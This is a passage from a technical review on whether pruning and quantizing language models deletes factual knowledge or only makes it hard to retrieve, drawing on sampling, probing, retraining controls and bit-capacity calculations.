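### Right answers that lose by a small margin

A less intrusive test is to let the network answer several times. This can't add information, because it changes neither the weights nor the prompt. Language models usually pick the most probable token at each step, and a right answer can drop to second or third place without becoming improbable.

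In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda and tested it on questions in nine languages. Pruning lowered the share of questions it answered correctly from 46.9% to 37.8%. When they instead sampled ten answers to each question from the network's probabilities and counted the question as correct if any of the ten was right, the share fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

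Ten attempts allow more lucky hits than one, so the pruned network's results need to be compared with the original's. Of the questions each network got wrong on its first attempt, the pruned network gave a right answer in at least one of ten samples for about 31%, and the original network did so for about 20%. Many of the pruned network's errors were therefore on questions it could still sometimes answer correctly.

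Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the original network could answer both freely and by multiple choice. After pruning, the network failed to produce the answer to 28% of these questions but still picked it from a list. For the questions in this group, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth out of about 152,000 tokens. Picking from a list is weaker evidence than sampling that the knowledge remains, because the list supplies the answer.

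The prompt always included the passage containing the answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether pruning deletes facts from the weights. It shows that a pruned network can stop giving an answer that is still in its prompt. The scoring may also exaggerate the damage. In one example, the original network answered that people discovered the Azores around 1427, and the pruned network answered "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues counted the second answer as wrong, although it is only less precise.

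Including an example question and answer in the prompt also helped, reducing the gap between the original and pruned networks from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. The example concerned a different passage, so it showed the network what kind of answer to write without revealing the answer itself. Smaller Qwen3 networks also lost the ability to pick the answer from a list, which could mean that pruning did deeper damage to them.

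Much of the knowledge that a damaged network seems to have lost can still be there, hidden by errors in how it formats its answers. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight language models with random changes, pruning and quantization, then asked them the same questions in several formats. One format required the network to write its answer twice. At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of the errors in this format broke the template, and 79% of those responses still contained the right answer. Even when Wang and Bagci checked only whether the right answer was present, writing an answer was more fragile than choosing one, so format explains only part of the loss.

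Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, reached a similar conclusion for pruning that removes whole structures. They found that the ability to follow instructions collapsed first, and that much of the loss on specialised subjects was probably a general failure to respond coherently. Retraining on instructions and responses recovered more than retraining on text from the subject itself. This fits displacement, because a network that had to relearn facts should benefit more from text about the subject. But retraining changes the weights, which makes any recovery harder to interpret.

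### Why recovery by retraining is ambiguous

If a pruned network can name the Strait of Messina again after retraining, it may have regained access to the name or learned it again from the retraining text. Xu and colleagues used 50 billion tokens, so it would be hard to rule out that the text mentioned the strait.

Using less text helps, but doesn't always show whether the knowledge was deleted or only hard to reach. Wagner and colleagues' reconstruction needed only 2,048 text samples, but it copied activations from a network that still has the facts, and those activations could contain information that isn't in the samples.

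Researchers can also measure how quickly the network relearns the missing knowledge. If traces of it remain, the network should need fewer training steps than one that never had it. It is hard to decide how many steps count as few. *Lost but not erased* (2026) solved this with control networks, in an experiment on speech models rather than compression. Some models learned German first and then switched to another language, as a child does after adoption abroad. They later relearned German to a fixed level of accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never encountered it, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had started with a different language. Some trace of German must have survived, but the reduction in steps doesn't measure how much. The trace may also be general, such as sensitivity to certain sounds, rather than knowledge of particular words.

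The equivalent control for a compressed network would be another network compressed in the same way but never trained on the facts in question. Training such a network would take a lot of computation if it were a large language model, so invented facts of the same kind would be a more practical substitute. If the compressed network relearns the names of musicians' real mothers faster than it learns made-up ones, it has probably kept some information about them, although real names may also be easier to guess.

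### Testing facts left out of the retraining

A better control is to retrain the network on half of the lost facts and test it on the other half. Retraining can restore the network's general ability to retrieve facts, but if the facts are independent, it can't teach the ones left out, so any of those the network recovers must already have been in its weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed this control to study unlearning, which tries to make a trained network lose chosen knowledge, such as how to build weapons. They also gave deletion an exact meaning. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A method has deleted the answer if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols,

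$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where θ is the network's original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

In one experiment, Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 8B unlearn the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. Across several unlearning methods and sets of facts from the network's original training, accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to at least 88% of its earlier level. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing contributes to that figure, but most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

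Researchers could collect facts that the original network gets right and the compressed one gets wrong, then retrain the compressed network on some of them and test it on the rest. Suppose they retrain it on 100 of 200 such facts, and it then answers 45 of the other 100 correctly. The retraining may have taught it to guess better, for instance by favouring common answers. To measure this, the researchers could repeat the test with invented facts, which the network can't have stored. If it gets 5 out of 100 invented facts right after training on others, guessing succeeds about 5% of the time. The network had then kept about (45 − 5)/(100 − 5), or 42%, of the facts it seemed to have lost. The remaining 58% may be gone, or the retraining may have failed to recover them.

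Neither Hoang and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues divided lost facts in this way. A negative result might also be weaker evidence of deletion after compression than after unlearning. Unlearning often applies one change that hides many facts together, so reversing it for some reverses it for the rest. Rounding errors may disrupt each fact differently. Retraining on the fact about Messina would then not restore the facts about a mountain or a musician's mother, even if the weights still held both. Yin and colleagues' claim that removing small weights does irreversible harm rests partly on failed recovery, so it calls for caution for the same reason.

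*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) applies the same logic to ordinary training. A small transformer first learned one collection of facts about invented people, and then trained only on new facts. Its recall of the old facts collapsed, then recovered as training on the new facts continued. Since the old facts never reappeared in training, the network must have kept them through the collapse. In a pretrained language model, subtracting a single direction from each weight update also restored recall of old facts. Such an update adds something to the weights that later training can cancel. Pruning and rounding, however, can turn different weights into the same weights, so subtraction may not be able to restore what was lost.

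### Looking for facts in the activations

Researchers can also look for a fact inside the compressed network without relying on the network's output. They train a probe, usually a simple classifier, to read the answer from the activations. The probe has to work on facts it was not trained on, because otherwise it could have memorized the answers itself. For example, they might train it to read the country from the activations for some cities and then test it on other cities.

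*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) compared quantized language models with their originals in this way, layer by layer. The quantized models still represented the difference between true and false statements, even when a deceptive prompt made them give false answers. A model can therefore give a wrong answer while its activations contain accurate information. But the prompt caused these errors, so the result is weak evidence about facts that rounding stops a network from stating.

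*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) directly studies facts that quantized models fail to recall. It uses probes and activation patching, which replaces some of the quantized network's activations with the original network's activations for the same question. If the answer returns, the later layers can still use the information when they receive a clean version. The paper distinguishes two kinds of failure. In one, rounding adds noise to the signal, but the network still processes it in roughly the same way. In the other, the errors are severe enough to break important components, and supplying clean activations for the subject of the question no longer helps.

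Patching shows where the process breaks down, but it doesn't test recovery in the way that rewording a question does, because the clean activations come from the original network and may already contain the answer. When patching works, the compressed network's later layers must be intact, but its earlier ones could still have lost the fact.

A probe's failure to find a fact is also weak evidence that the fact was deleted. Probes read activations, which contain only what the network computes for a given input, and a fact can remain in the weights without affecting those activations. Deeb and Roger point to networks that had undergone unlearning, where probes had failed to find knowledge that other people had extracted with specially designed prompts.

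### How many facts the weights can hold

Failing to recover knowledge from a compressed network can prove that the knowledge was deleted only if the network has too few bits left to store it. Counting the bits can show whether it has too few.

A weight stored in b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so a network with P such weights has 2^(bP) possible settings. If it has to recall K bits of facts that nobody could guess, there are 2ᴷ possible sets of facts, and each needs its own setting. Perfect recall therefore requires

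$$bP\ge K$$

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, proved a more general version that allows for imperfect recall. To measure how much networks store in practice, they also trained small language models on biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender at random. These details contain about 47.6 bits of information per person, excluding the name. After training on each fact 1,000 times, networks of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight.

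A network with a billion weights could then hold 2 billion bits of facts. Rounding each weight to 4 bits leaves room for up to 4 billion bits, so nothing has to be lost. With 2-bit weights, the facts would only just fit. With 1-bit weights, the network could hold at most 1 billion bits, so at least half of the information must be lost, and no prompt, probe or retraining on other facts could recover all of it.

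The ceiling on storage almost never shows whether pruning deleted knowledge or only made it hard to reach, because the pruned network usually still has enough capacity to hold all of it. If half of the billion weights are zero and the others keep 16 bits, the remaining weights can hold 8 billion bits, and the pattern of zeros can hold nearly another billion. Even at 90% sparsity, the total is about 2.07 billion bits, just enough for the original 2 billion.

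But a ceiling is only the most that the best possible choice of weights could store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding weights to 8 bits left the stored knowledge intact, while rounding them to 4 bits with a method based on GPTQ reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight, far below the ceiling of 4. GPTQ doesn't search all possible 4-bit networks for one that holds the same facts.

In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) measured the gap more directly by comparing networks rounded after training with networks trained at low precision from the start. The table gives the results in bits of knowledge per weight for networks of about 27 million weights. Ternary weights have three possible values. The two figures in the last column come from different schedules for reducing the training step size.

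| Precision | Ceiling | Rounded with GPTQ | Trained at that precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no rounding | 16 | – | 1.72, 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 8 | 1.67 | 1.59, 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 0.14 | 1.00, 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 3 | 0.00 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Ternary | 1.58 | 0.00 | 0.16, 0.41 |

The ternary networks kept 4 bits in their first and last layers, so their true ceiling is higher. Networks trained at 4 bits stored up to 1.23 bits per weight, nearly nine times as much as GPTQ preserved, so lack of capacity can't explain most of what GPTQ lost. GPTQ's 4-bit result is also only a fifth of the 0.7 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li reported, so neither figure is a general property of 4-bit weights.

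A score of zero in this table doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Both teams calculate stored knowledge from the probabilities that the network gives to the right answers, so a fact that is still stored but can't be retrieved counts as missing. An error in one attribute can also lower the score enough to obscure what is stored about the others. Suppose a network has stored everything about a person except the birth month. If it gives all twelve months equal probability, it loses 3.6 of the 47.6 bits. If it favors a wrong month so strongly that the right one has a probability of one in a billion, it loses about 30 bits, even though its knowledge of the other attributes is the same. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced a sudden drop in their ternary networks' scores to this kind of error about the birth month, and they leave open how much knowledge those networks had lost.

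To prove deletion in a real language model, we would also need to know how full the original was. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored only about 1 bit per weight when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth. A model trained on web pages may therefore hold much less than 2 bits of facts per weight, and a 1-bit version might still have room for them. The limit could also be higher than 2 bits. If it is 3.6 bits per weight, the upper estimate that Li cites, a full network could not fit into 3-bit weights without losing something. Even then, counting bits gives only the minimum total loss and doesn't identify which facts were lost.
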